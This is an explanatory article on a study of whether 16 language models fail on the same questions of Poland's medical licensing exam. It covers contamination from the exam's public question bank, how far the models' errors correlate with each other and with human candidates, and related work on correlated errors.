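# Do language models fail on the same medical questions? The study by Andrew Bean and colleagues

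## What did the study test, and how?

*Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* is a 2024 study that compares 16 language models on 874 questions from Poland's medical licensing exam. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models. Andrew M. Bean, Karolina Korgul, Felix Krones and Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford wrote the study with Robert McCraith of McCraith IT Solutions. They wanted to know whether models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, and whether people find those questions hard too.

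Total scores don't show whether models fail on the same questions. Developers usually report a model's result on a medical test as one number, the share of correct answers on a standard collection of questions. Three collections were common at the time: MedQA, with questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and MMLU, a general test that includes several medical subjects. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. They may miss the same 20 questions or entirely different ones, and if their errors were independent, both models would miss about four of the same questions. A second model can correct the first only where the first is wrong and the second is right, so its value as a check depends on how much their errors overlap. Measuring that overlap requires every model's answer to every question.

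### Three versions of the paper

The study appeared in three versions, and the method changed after the first. In the first version, *Exploring the Landscape of Large Language Models In Medical Question Answering* (October 2023), Korgul, Bean and colleagues tested nine models on 975 questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Llama. Korgul was listed first, with a note that Korgul and Bean had contributed equally.

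The team asked each model for a letter and an explanation, allowed up to 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), and left unclear answers out of the score. This excluded many of the weaker models' answers. The smallest Llama 2 gave a usable answer to only 40.4% of the questions, so its score is based on about 394 questions, while GPT-3.5 gave one to 98.6%. Comparing models question by question is unreliable when their scored answers cover different questions. Korgul and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a single letter, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed it consistently.

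A second version, in March 2024, covered eight models and 874 questions and dropped the explanations. The third, in October 2024, kept the 874 questions, doubled the number of models to 16 and took the present title. Its authors presented it on 14 December 2024 at *AIM-FM*, a workshop on medical foundation models at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The newer models included Claude Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and 3.1, and one listed as "GPT-4o Turbo", a label that combines the names of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All of the models have since been superseded, and their scores show how models performed in 2023 and 2024.

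### The exam and its questions

The exam is the LEK (Lekarski Egzamin Końcowy, "final medical exam"). Candidates have four hours to answer 200 multiple-choice questions, each with five options and one correct answer. The pass mark is 56%. Candidates must pass to get a licence to practise, and the score is also the main criterion when doctors compete for specialist training, according to Beata Pepłońska, director of the state examination centre that runs the exam, in *Wyniki egzaminów LEK i LDEK*. Many candidates who have already passed sit it again to try for a better score.

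Bean's team took the 1,000 questions from the five sittings between spring 2021 and spring 2023. They removed 25 that the exam board had marked as out of date and, from the second version on, 101 repeats. The remaining 874 cover ten subjects. The health minister's *Rozporządzenie Ministra Zdrowia w sprawie Lekarskiego Egzaminu Końcowego i Lekarsko-Dentystycznego Egzaminu Końcowego* (2021) sets the number of questions per sitting at 39 on internal diseases, 29 on paediatrics, 27 on surgery, 26 on obstetrics and gynaecology, 20 each on family medicine and emergency medicine, 14 on psychiatry, 10 on bioethics and medical law, 8 on public health and 7 on medical certification, which concerns matters such as a patient's fitness for work. The same regulation lets candidates object to a question, and a commission can then invalidate it. The answer key, the official list of correct answers, can therefore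 be corrected, but only where somebody notices a fault.

What drew the researchers to the LEK was its human data. The exam centre releases, for every question, the share of candidates who chose each option, along with two indices. Korgul and colleagues knew of no other set of medical questions that allowed such a comparison. Both indices start from the candidates with the highest and lowest total scores. Let $T$ be the success rate on a question among the top 27% of candidates and $B$ the rate among the bottom 27%. Then

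$$\text{index of difficulty} = \frac{T+B}{2}, \qquad \text{discriminative power index} = T-B.$$

The index of difficulty has a misleading name, since a higher value means an easier question. The second index is high when strong candidates know the answer and weak ones do not. Across the 975 questions in the first version, the two indices averaged 0.82 and 0.20, which corresponds to a success rate of 92% in the top group and 72% in the bottom group. These rates have little sampling noise because thousands of people sit each exam (4,779 in spring 2021 and 7,375 that autumn).

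### Prompts and scoring

The study used the English version of the exam, which the centre produces for foreign candidates. By regulation, it must be a translation of that sitting's Polish test. Working in English helps weak models more than strong ones. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the same LEK questions in both languages. A small Llama 3.1 scored more than 13 percentage points higher in English, while a large one scored less than 2 points higher.

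Bean's team shuffled the answer options once and used the same order for every model, which keeps the comparison between models fair. But language models can be sensitive to an option's position, and if several favor the same position, an unlucky order will make them fail together for reasons unrelated to medicine. Testing each question in several random orders would have separated these failures from medical ones. Shuffling is also harder with LEK questions because some options refer to others by letter. In a question about six-month-old infants in the Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych's *Baza pytań do Lekarskiego Egzaminu Końcowego* (2023), option D is that A and B are true, and option E is that A, B and C are. Unless the letters inside such options are updated to match the new order, the answer in the key no longer fits the shuffled question.

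The prompt contained no worked examples and asked for a single letter, without any reasoning first. The test therefore records which answer a model favours immediately, and a model that would have reached the right answer by writing out its steps could still be marked wrong. Human candidates had an average of 72 seconds per question, which gave them time to rule out options or redo a calculation.

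The team collected answers differently from open and closed models. With open models, whose files anyone can download and run, they could read the probability of each possible next token. They restricted the choice to the letters A to E, so an open model always gave a valid answer. Closed models run on their makers' servers, and the team marked their replies wrong if they broke the required format. A closed model could therefore lose a point for its formatting as well as for choosing the wrong option. The effect is probably small, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had reliably answered with single letters in 2023. The team also tried a second prompt and found consistent results.

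They scored the models in two ways. For question $i$, let $p_i(k)$ be the probability that the model gives to option $k$, with the five probabilities adding up to 1, and let $c_i$ be the correct option in the answer key. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k p_i(k) = c_i\}, \qquad \text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(c_i).$$

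Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions where the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Expected accuracy is the average probability the model gives the correct option.

For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.40, B 0.30, C 0.15, D 0.10 and E 0.05. If the correct answer is A, the question adds 1 to the sum for top-1 accuracy and 0.40 to the sum for expected accuracy. If the correct answer is B, it adds 0 and 0.30. Top-1 accuracy counts only whether the model's most probable answer is correct, while expected accuracy also reflects how much probability the model gave the correct answer. A model that gave all five options equal probability would average 0.20 on either measure. The two measures are nearly equal when a model puts almost all its probability on one option, as most models in the study did.

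### Had the models and the candidates seen the questions before?

The study relies heavily on two assumptions about its data. The first is that the models had not been trained on the questions. If a model's training data contains test questions or their answers, which is called contamination, the model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues thought contamination unlikely because collecting LEK questions takes a lot of work. The second assumption is that the candidates' results measure how hard a question is.

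A change in Polish law complicates both. The examination centre must keep a question bank and publish it online before each sitting. Each 200-question exam then has 60 new questions (30%) and 140 from the bank (70%). Within seven days of a sitting, the centre publishes all the exam's questions with the correct answers and adds them to the bank.

The 70% rule applied to all five of the study's sittings. Under the consolidated statute published by the Sejm (2021), the lower house of Poland's parliament, the rule took effect on 1 January 2021, and the exam centre had until 15 October 2020 to open the bank. Candidates for the first sitting, in February 2021, therefore had about four months with the bank. Grzybowski and colleagues date the rule from 2022, which would exclude the first two sittings. Other parts of the same reform started in January 2022, which may explain the later date.

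Of the original 1,000 questions, 700 came from a public question bank. Even if all 126 questions the team removed had come from the bank, 574 of the remaining 874, or 66%, would still have been public before candidates sat the exam. The 101 repeats also reflect this reuse. Grzybowski and colleagues put the bank at 2,870 questions, and five random draws of 140 from a bank of that size would produce about 65 repeats by chance. The rest of the 874 went online within a week of their sitting, the last by early March 2023, early enough to be available for training models released in 2024.

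Collecting the questions is also less laborious than Bean and colleagues supposed. Grzybowski and colleagues used automated tools to gather 22 LEK sittings in Polish and 14 in English from web quizzes and PDF files. A simple web crawler may fail to collect questions from an interactive quiz, so Bean and colleagues' point holds to some extent for past papers in that form, but much less for the question bank. The family-medicine part of the bank, for instance, is an ordinary PDF that lists each question with all five options. The Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych also publishes an English edition, the *Database of questions for the Medical Final Examination (LEK)*, and updated most of it in May 2026.

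The questions' availability does not prove that any model learned the answers. GPT-4 scored about the same on the first sitting in the 2023 version (84.3%) as on the last (83.4%). These scores are not a reliable test for contamination, even though older questions have had more time to reach a training set, because 140 questions in even the newest sitting were already public through the bank. The study did not check for contamination directly; other researchers did so on Polish exams in 2026.

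For the human candidates the effect of the bank is plain to see. Pepłońska gives these national results:

| Sitting | Mean score (out of 200) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 127.9 | 84% |
| Autumn 2018 | 133.8 | 88% |
| Spring 2019 | 121.7 | 75% |
| Autumn 2019 | 129.0 | 84% |
| Spring 2020 | 131.5 | 85% |
| Autumn 2020 | 122.5 | 77% |
| Spring 2021 | 167.3 | 98% |
| Autumn 2021 | 161.4 | 98% |

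The mean rose by almost 45 points in the first sitting under the new rule, which is also the first in the dataset. A change in who sat the exam cannot account for the rise, because in spring 2021 people who had graduated more than two years earlier averaged 153 points and first-time candidates 157, both far above any national mean of the previous three years. If candidates got about 61% of the 60 new questions right, as their predecessors had on the whole exam in autumn 2020, they must have got roughly 93% of the bank questions right to reach the mean of 167.3.

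On 8 September 2023, the presidium of the Naczelna Rada Lekarska, the council of Poland's medical chamber, declared in *PNRL* (2023) that the LEK in this form did not reliably assess whether doctors were ready to practise and could not rank them for specialist training. It named the very small question bank as one of the main causes. The presidium asked parliament to set a pass mark of 60% and either replace the bank with a syllabus or enlarge it to about 10,000 questions and draw at most 20% of the exam from it. The chamber had an interest in the matter because it was opposing new medical courses at universities it considered unprepared, but the jump in scores supports its complaint about the bank.

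In the human baseline, spring success rates come mostly from people on a second or later attempt. Pepłońska counts only 525 first-time candidates among the 4,779 who took the exam in spring 2021, compared with 4,429 of 7,375 in the autumn.

The index of difficulty in these data therefore depends on at least two things, how hard the medicine is and whether candidates could study that exact question in advance. The discriminative power index has the same problem, since a wide gap between top and bottom candidates may arise because the top candidates worked through more of the question bank, not because they know more medicine. If the bank was also in the models' training data, it would have made the same questions easier for both people and models. Both could then do well on the same questions without finding the same medicine easy.

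## Do the models fail on the same questions, and are these the ones people find hard?

GPT-4o, which the paper lists as "GPT-4o Turbo", answered 84.2% of the 874 questions correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 79.3%, and Phi 3 Medium, a small open model from Microsoft, scored 67.6%. The human candidates averaged 82.1%. GPT-4o's lead of about two percentage points over them is small. It equals about four points out of 200, and Grzybowski and colleagues give a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points for candidates' scores in recent sittings. A model's score also varies with the questions and the set-up. GPT-4o scored 88.8% when Grzybowski and colleagues tested it on 2,725 English questions from 14 sittings.

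### How far the models' errors overlap

Bean's team measured the overlap by correlating each pair of models' results question by question. The correlation is 1 if both models succeed and fail on the same questions, and 0 if one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. Among the seven main models, every pair had a correlation between 0.39 and 0.58. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus come from competing companies, yet their correlation was 0.58, the same as between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two generations of Meta's models. Correlations among the older models were generally lower.

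A correlation of 0.58 is hard to picture, but together with the two models' scores it gives an estimate of how many questions both got wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the models' error rates and $r$ their correlation. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}\sqrt{e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. The second is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two records of right and wrong answers. For GPT-4o and Claude the error rates are 0.158 and 0.207, so the chance term is 0.033. The second term is 0.58 × 0.365 × 0.405, or 0.086. The sum is 0.118, which is about 104 of the 874 questions. These counts are estimates from the paper's rounded figures, not results that the paper reports:

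| | If errors were independent | With a correlation of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 584 | 659 |
| Only GPT-4o right | 152 | 77 |
| Only Claude 3 Opus right | 109 | 34 |
| Both wrong | 29 | 104 |

GPT-4o missed 138 questions, and Claude missed about 75% of those. If their errors had been independent, Claude would have missed 21%. As a check on GPT-4o, Claude would therefore have had the right answer to about 34 of the 138 questions, instead of the 109 expected with independent errors. GPT-4o would have been more useful as a check on Claude, since it correctly answered 77 of the 181 questions Claude missed.

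The estimate assumes that the correlations were calculated from right and wrong answers. In the March 2024 version, Bean and colleagues instead used the probability that each model gave to the correct option. This makes little difference for models that put nearly all their probability on one option.

By the same formula, Phi 3 Medium also missed about 75% of the questions that GPT-4o missed, even though the correlation between the two models is only 0.40. This is partly because Phi 3 makes more errors overall, so it would miss more of those questions by chance (32%, against 21% for Claude).

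Unequal accuracy also limits how high a correlation can go. Two records can have a correlation of 1 only if they are identical, and Phi 3 made about 283 errors to GPT-4o's 138. Even if Phi 3 had missed every question that GPT-4o missed, it would have had another 145 errors that GPT-4o did not make. When model 1 is the more accurate of the two, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1(1-e_2)}{e_2(1-e_1)}}.$$

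The upper limit on the correlation is about 0.85 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.63 for GPT-4o and Phi 3. The observed correlations of 0.58 and 0.40 are 68% and 64% of those limits, so the two pairs differ much less relative to their limits than in raw correlation.

The same limit affects the older models. In the March 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo (82.7%) and the largest Llama 2 (51.0%) had a correlation of 0.33, but their scores were so far apart that it could not have exceeded about 0.47. By the formula above, Llama 2 also got wrong roughly 85% of the questions GPT-4 Turbo got wrong, compared with 49% expected by chance. Low correlations between older models are therefore not good evidence that their errors overlapped less.

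*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that overlap grows with accuracy. It used a stricter measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On two large collections of general test results, more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, especially when both models in the pair were accurate. The LEK correlations can't confirm this, because they count a shared failure whichever wrong options the models choose.

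Models with a common origin did not have unusually high correlations in the March results. Med42 and Meditron are both versions of Llama 2 with further training on medical text, and the correlations among the three were between 0.39 and 0.50. The highest correlation, 0.62, was between Google's PaLM 2 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Bean and colleagues remarked that these two have little in common. Their scores were almost the same (62.9% and 62.4%), so unequal accuracy hardly limited how high their correlation could be. The 0.62 is also less certain than the other figures because Google's interface gave only the five most probable next tokens. For most questions these included just one of the answer letters, so the team had to estimate the remaining probabilities.

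Phi 2, another small Microsoft model, scored 19.8%, about what guessing would give. Its correlations with the other seven models ranged from −0.11 to 0.11. A model that doesn't know the subject and guesses will miss the same questions as other models only by chance.

Bean and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" of shared strengths and weaknesses. Korgul and colleagues had used the same words in October 2023, when they reported a correlation of 0.34 between GPT-4 and the average of the other models. "Weak" understates the evidence that the models' errors overlap. With 874 questions, a correlation of about 0.07 would be statistically significant by the usual test, and the lowest correlation among the seven main models is 0.39. If Claude misses three-quarters of the questions that GPT-4o misses, the overlap is not small either. "Weak" better describes the evidence that these shared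 failures reflect shared gaps in medical knowledge, since an error in the answer key could also make models fail together.

### Are these the questions people find hard?

The models fail on the questions people find hard only to a limited extent. The correlation between a model's results and the candidates' average score on each question was 0.20 to 0.29, well below the correlations between models. Averaging over thousands of people removes most random noise, which should have made the human correlations higher than they would be with any single candidate. The closest comparison is in the first version of the study, where Korgul and colleagues used averages for both the other models and the candidates. GPT-4's results had a correlation of 0.34 with the other models' average and 0.26 with the candidates'. For PaLM 2, the figures were 0.39 and 0.23.

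The study's other measure of human difficulty gives lower figures. Correlations with the index of difficulty were only 0.09 to 0.13. Positive values mean that models did better on questions that were easier for people, so the direction is the same, but the two measures should agree much more closely than this. The Centrum Egzaminów Medycznych points out that the index is not the same as the percentage of correct answers, because it omits candidates with middling scores. That can't make much difference. Let $M$ be the success rate of the middle 46% of candidates, with $T$ and $B$ the rates for the top and bottom 27% as before. Then

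$$\text{average score} = 0.27T + 0.46M + 0.27B.$$

If $M$ lies between $B$ and $T$, the average score differs from the index by at most $0.23(T-B)$. The gap between the top and bottom groups, $T-B$, averages 0.20, so the two measures differ by less than five percentage points for a typical question. The paper does not explain why the models' correlations with the two measures are so different.

An independent test suggests that the figures for the index are too low. Rosoł, Gąsior and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, used three of the same five sittings and ran each model at two settings of randomness. In English, GPT-4's correlation with the index of difficulty ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 and averaged 0.31. In the March 2024 version of the Oxford study, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the index was only 0.16, but its correlation with the candidates'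 average score was 0.31, the same as Rosoł and colleagues' average for the index. The Oxford team's index correlation may be lower because they paired some questions with the wrong index values, although nothing in the paper confirms this. The correlations with average scores seem safer to use.

Although these correlations are low, the questions that GPT-4 got right were noticeably easier for candidates than those it got wrong. Rosoł and colleagues found a difference of 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations in English. The correlations are low partly because GPT-4 made few errors, so it still correctly answered most of the questions that people found hard.

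The models' correlations with the discriminative power index were −0.09 to −0.14. Bean and colleagues read similar figures in March 2024 as a tendency to do worse on questions that only the best candidates answer correctly. The index is not independent of difficulty, however. Since $T$ can't be more than 1,

$$T-B \le 2(1-\text{index of difficulty}).$$

A question with a difficulty index of 0.95 can have a discriminative power of at most 0.10, while one with an index of 0.70 can reach 0.60. Only harder questions can therefore have high discriminative power, so the negative correlations may only reflect that models do somewhat worse on harder questions. In the test by Rosoł and colleagues, the English correlation for GPT-4 was statistically significant in only one of the three sittings.

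The comparison with people is harder to make with later models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each of which more than 300 medical students had tried. The researchers treated the models as a class of examinees and estimated each question's difficulty for them with a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the examinee's ability and the question's difficulty. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.134. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. In the easiest third, there was no question that most of the models failed.

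The models' remaining errors may still be related to human difficulty. For three-quarters of the questions, at least 90% of the models answered correctly, which leaves few differences in difficulty to rank. Among mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, Li and colleagues found fewer that nearly all models could solve and a higher correlation with human difficulty, 0.386.

### The question bank and the value of an assistant

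On the LEK, candidates could study some of the questions beforehand in the public question bank. If they got about 93% of the bank questions and 61% of the new ones right, as the spring 2021 scores suggest, that gap alone would make success rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Much of the variation in how hard people found the questions may therefore reflect which ones they had been able to study.

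The candidates' advantage on the bank questions could have lowered or raised the correlations between their results and the models'. If the models had not seen the bank, only the candidates had this advantage, so the correlations are lower than they would be if nobody had seen the questions. If the bank was in the models' training data, the correlations are too high. The published correlations combine bank questions with new ones, so they don't show which happened.

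In the March 2024 version, Bean and colleagues argue that the more a model's expertise resembles a person's, the less it adds as a medical assistant, because it brings less new information. The principle is reasonable, but these results are a poor basis for applying it. Correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 indicate only a slight resemblance, and the candidates had learned some of their answers from the question bank, whereas a doctor seeing a patient has no such list to study from.

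A correlation with the average candidate also can't measure how much a model would help an individual doctor, which depends on how often the model is right when that doctor is wrong. Suppose 80% of candidates get a question right. The question counts as fairly easy, and a model that also gets it right adds to the correlation, but the model could still have helped the 20% who got it wrong.

### Length, confidence and subject

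To find what predicts whether a model answers correctly, Bean's team also fitted a logistic regression for each model, first with the length of the question and then with the model's confidence. A logistic regression describes how the odds of a correct answer, $P/(1-P)$, change with a predictor. For length, the predictor was the natural logarithm of the number of words, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by $2^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the fitted coefficient.

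For Phi 3 Medium, doubling a question's length multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61, so a 68% chance on one question would become about 56% on a question twice as long. The effect was not statistically significant for the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, though they make few errors, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Seven months earlier, in March 2024, Bean and colleagues had noted that the effect was more pronounced for the largest models. GPT-4 Turbo's coefficient was then −0.57, which means that doubling the length multiplied its odds by 0.67. That pattern had not clearly carried over to newer models. Length may also stand in for something else, such as whether a question describes a patient or asks for a single fact.

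A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its preferred option. In the March 2024 results, higher confidence was associated with higher odds of a correct answer for every model except Phi 2. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest coefficient, 1.85, so its odds of being right were $e^{1.85 \times 0.4}$, or about 2.1, times as high at a confidence of 0.9 as at 0.5. Meditron had the smallest significant coefficient, 0.66, which gives a factor of 1.3 for the same increase in confidence.

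If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence had matched its chance of being right, its odds of a correct answer would have risen ninefold between a confidence of 0.5 and one of 0.9, from 1 (right half the time) to 9 (right 90% of the time). The actual increase was much smaller. Its confidence gave some indication of which answers to trust, but 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of being right. Phi 2 often gave a high probability to answers that were in effect guesses.

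Scores by subject differ more between models and people than the overall averages do. The March 2024 version gives these percentages:

| Subject | Questions | Candidates | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral | Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 61 | 75.6 | 85.2 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Family medicine | 87 | 81.6 | 72.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 55.2 |
| Bioethics and medical law | 46 | 83.6 | 76.1 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 63.0 |
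| Medical jurisprudence | 31 | 84.1 | 67.7 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 64.5 |
| Public health | 34 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.3 |
| All ten subjects | 874 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 64.8 |

Psychiatry was the candidates' worst subject, but most models did better there than on the exam as a whole. Medical jurisprudence, the study's name for medical certification, was the candidates' best subject and the worst for six of the eight models. Bean and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly because the subject involves Polish law, and much of the legal text in their training data comes from other countries.

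The jurisprudence scores are imprecise because they are based on only 31 questions. GPT-4 Turbo got 21 right, and GPT-4o got 25 right (80.6%) in the later version. Those four questions are the difference between an apparent weakness and a score close to GPT-4o's overall result. Chance alone leaves a range of about 64% to 91% around GPT-4o's score.

Chance affects the scores in family medicine less, because it has 87 questions. All seven models that scored above guessing level did worse there than on the exam as a whole, while the candidates scored close to their average. But the models tend to miss the same questions, so their low scores are not independent evidence. A small group of difficult or faulty questions could have lowered all seven.

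## What do shared errors show about what the models know?

When two models miss the same question, the simplest explanation is that neither has learned the fact it tests, but both may have learned the same mistake, the wording may mislead them, or the answer key may be wrong. Bean and colleagues name three possible causes, all from earlier research: training data that cover the same subjects, patterns in the wording of questions, and artefacts such as the order of the options. They attribute the weak scores on legal questions to foreign law in the training data, but they don't discuss whether the answer key still contains errors.

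The causes have very different implications, and most would affect which wrong options the models choose:

| Cause of the shared failure | What it would mean | Wrong options to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lack the fact | The models have the same gap | Spread out, if the models guess |
| The training data repeat a mistake, or give another country's law | The models have learned the same falsehood | Mostly the same one |
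| The wording stresses a misleading detail | The models may know the medicine but misapply it | Mostly the same one |
| The models favour a position in the list | Nothing about medicine | Those in that position |
| The question is hard for anyone | The models need not have anything else in common | Spread out, or the one that also attracts people |
| The answer key is wrong or disputed | The models may be right | The same one, which may be the true answer |

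### Why right-or-wrong records can't separate the causes

A question-level correlation cannot distinguish these causes, because each gives both models a 0. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus shared an estimated 104 failures on the LEK, with a correlation of 0.58. If the answer key were wrong on 100 questions, both models failed all of them, and their other errors were independent, they would share about four more failures by chance, which gives the same total and correlation. The figures would also be the same if the key were right and both models had learned a falsehood about each of those 100 questions. The key is unlikely to contain 100 errors, since the board had flagged only 25 of the original 1,000 questions, but the correlation is compatible with any mixture of causes.

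The candidates' results help to assess one cause. If two models failed together only because some questions are hard for anyone, an adjustment for the candidates' scores should remove most of the correlation. Let $r_{12}$ be the correlation between the two models, and $r_{1h}$ and $r_{2h}$ their correlations with the candidates' average scores. The adjusted figure, the partial correlation, is

$$r_{12 \cdot h} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1h}r_{2h}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1h}^2)(1-r_{2h}^2)}}.$$

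For GPT-4o and Claude, the three correlations are 0.58, 0.23 and 0.22, and the partial correlation is 0.56. The adjustment barely changes the correlation between the two models, so how hard people find the questions seems to explain very little of the overlap. However, the candidates' scores are an imperfect measure of difficulty because of the question bank.

Knowing which wrong option each model chose would narrow the possibilities further. LEK questions have four wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one in about 26 of the 104 shared failures. A much higher number would mean that something leads both models to the same option. Someone with medical knowledge would still have to read the questions to find the cause, because a common falsehood, misleading wording and an incorrect answer key can all produce identical errors.

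Bean's team had the models' answers for this test, but their paper reports only whether the answers were correct. With the exam centre's data, they could also have checked whether models and people choose the same wrong answers.

### Do models choose the same wrong answers?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg counted identical errors on a large scale. They took the models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test results. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other is Stanford University's HELM. Both use MMLU questions, only some of which are medical.

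| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
| Identical errors, as a share of shared failures | 42% | 60% |
| Share expected from random wrong choices | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some of the closest pairs of models had no known connection. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test.

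But random choice is a low standard of comparison. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so two people who both miss a question will also pick the same wrong option more often than they would by chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may choose those more often.

To find out what predicts identical errors, they fitted a regression across all pairs of models. For HELM, the predicted share of shared failures that are identical errors is

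$$0.602 + 0.022\,S + 0.055\,a_1 + 0.054\,a_2 + 0.026\,a_1a_2,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the same company made both models and 0 otherwise, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations from the average. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average, the prediction is about 74%. For two that are equally far below average, it is 52%. Having the same maker adds only 2 percentage points.

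In the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company adds 6.6 points to the prediction for a pair of models, and sharing a base architecture (the model's underlying design) adds 7.6. Kim and colleagues could test architecture only there, because the makers of many HELM models don't publish it. Accuracy has a smaller effect than in HELM. For two models of different origin, the prediction is 45% if both are strong and 39% if both are weak. The regressions account for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

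The link with accuracy could mean that better models learn the same falsehoods, but faulty questions could also produce it. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3 of every 100 questions, and both models in a pair choose the true answer to those three. On their other shared failures, they choose the same wrong option half the time. A weak pair with 30 shared failures per 100 questions would then give identical answers on 55% of those failures, and a strong pair with only six would do so on 75%. The strong models would agree more often because faulty questions make up a larger fraction of their shared failures.

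Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. The other term, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models have expected accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$ and each question has $n$ options, then

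$$c_{\text{exp}} = q_1q_2 + \frac{(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}{n-1}.$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Applying CAPA to the LEK shows how much information a right-or-wrong record leaves out. Assuming GPT-4o and Claude put all their probability on the option they chose, CAPA would be 0.61 if they chose the same wrong option on all 104 questions they both failed, and 0.24 if they never did. A correlation of 0.58 is compatible with either value.

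Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two general tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main reason for the trend.

Bean and colleagues predicted that many future models would follow the patterns they saw, because developers use similar architectures, training data and training objectives. The results from Kim's and Goel's teams support that prediction to the extent that models become more accurate, since more accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. But Goel's team and part of Kim's study used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two findings are not fully independent. Both teams also mainly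 compared stronger with weaker models and did not follow the same developers over time. After Kim's team adjusted for accuracy and the other factors in their Hugging Face regression, a model's generation made almost no difference (about 0.3 percentage points per standard deviation).

### What later medical tests add

The largest medical count comes from two closely related models. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination*, gave both models 11,400 questions from the exams of 2004 to 2022. R1 missed 999 and V3 missed 1,014. Both models missed 715 of the same questions, compared with about 89 if their errors had been independent. These counts give a question-level correlation of 0.68, higher than for any pair in the LEK study.

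DeepSeek built both models from the same base model, so a large overlap is unsurprising. Liao and colleagues attribute the similar results to shared training data. R1 had much more training in step-by-step reasoning, yet the two scored 91.2% and 91.1%. The close scores fit their explanation, since extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, but both models would also get a faulty question wrong.

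Liao and colleagues did not report how many of the 715 were identical errors, but describe one. A 25-year-old student, tired from preparing for exams, suddenly develops chills and a fever and coughs up blood. The answer key gives pneumococcal pneumonia, but both models chose caseous pneumonia, a form of tuberculosis. Both treated a patchy shadow on the chest X-ray as a sign of tuberculosis. R1's explanation also included a white blood cell count that was only slightly raised, while V3's included the possibility that stress had reactivated a latent infection.

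#### Convergence on a misleading clue

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested 34 models from many companies on 169 radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with a report of relevant evidence, which was the same for all the models. The team looked for questions on which at least 80% of the models chose the same option and fewer than 40% were right. They found one such question when the models were unaided and three when the models had the report.

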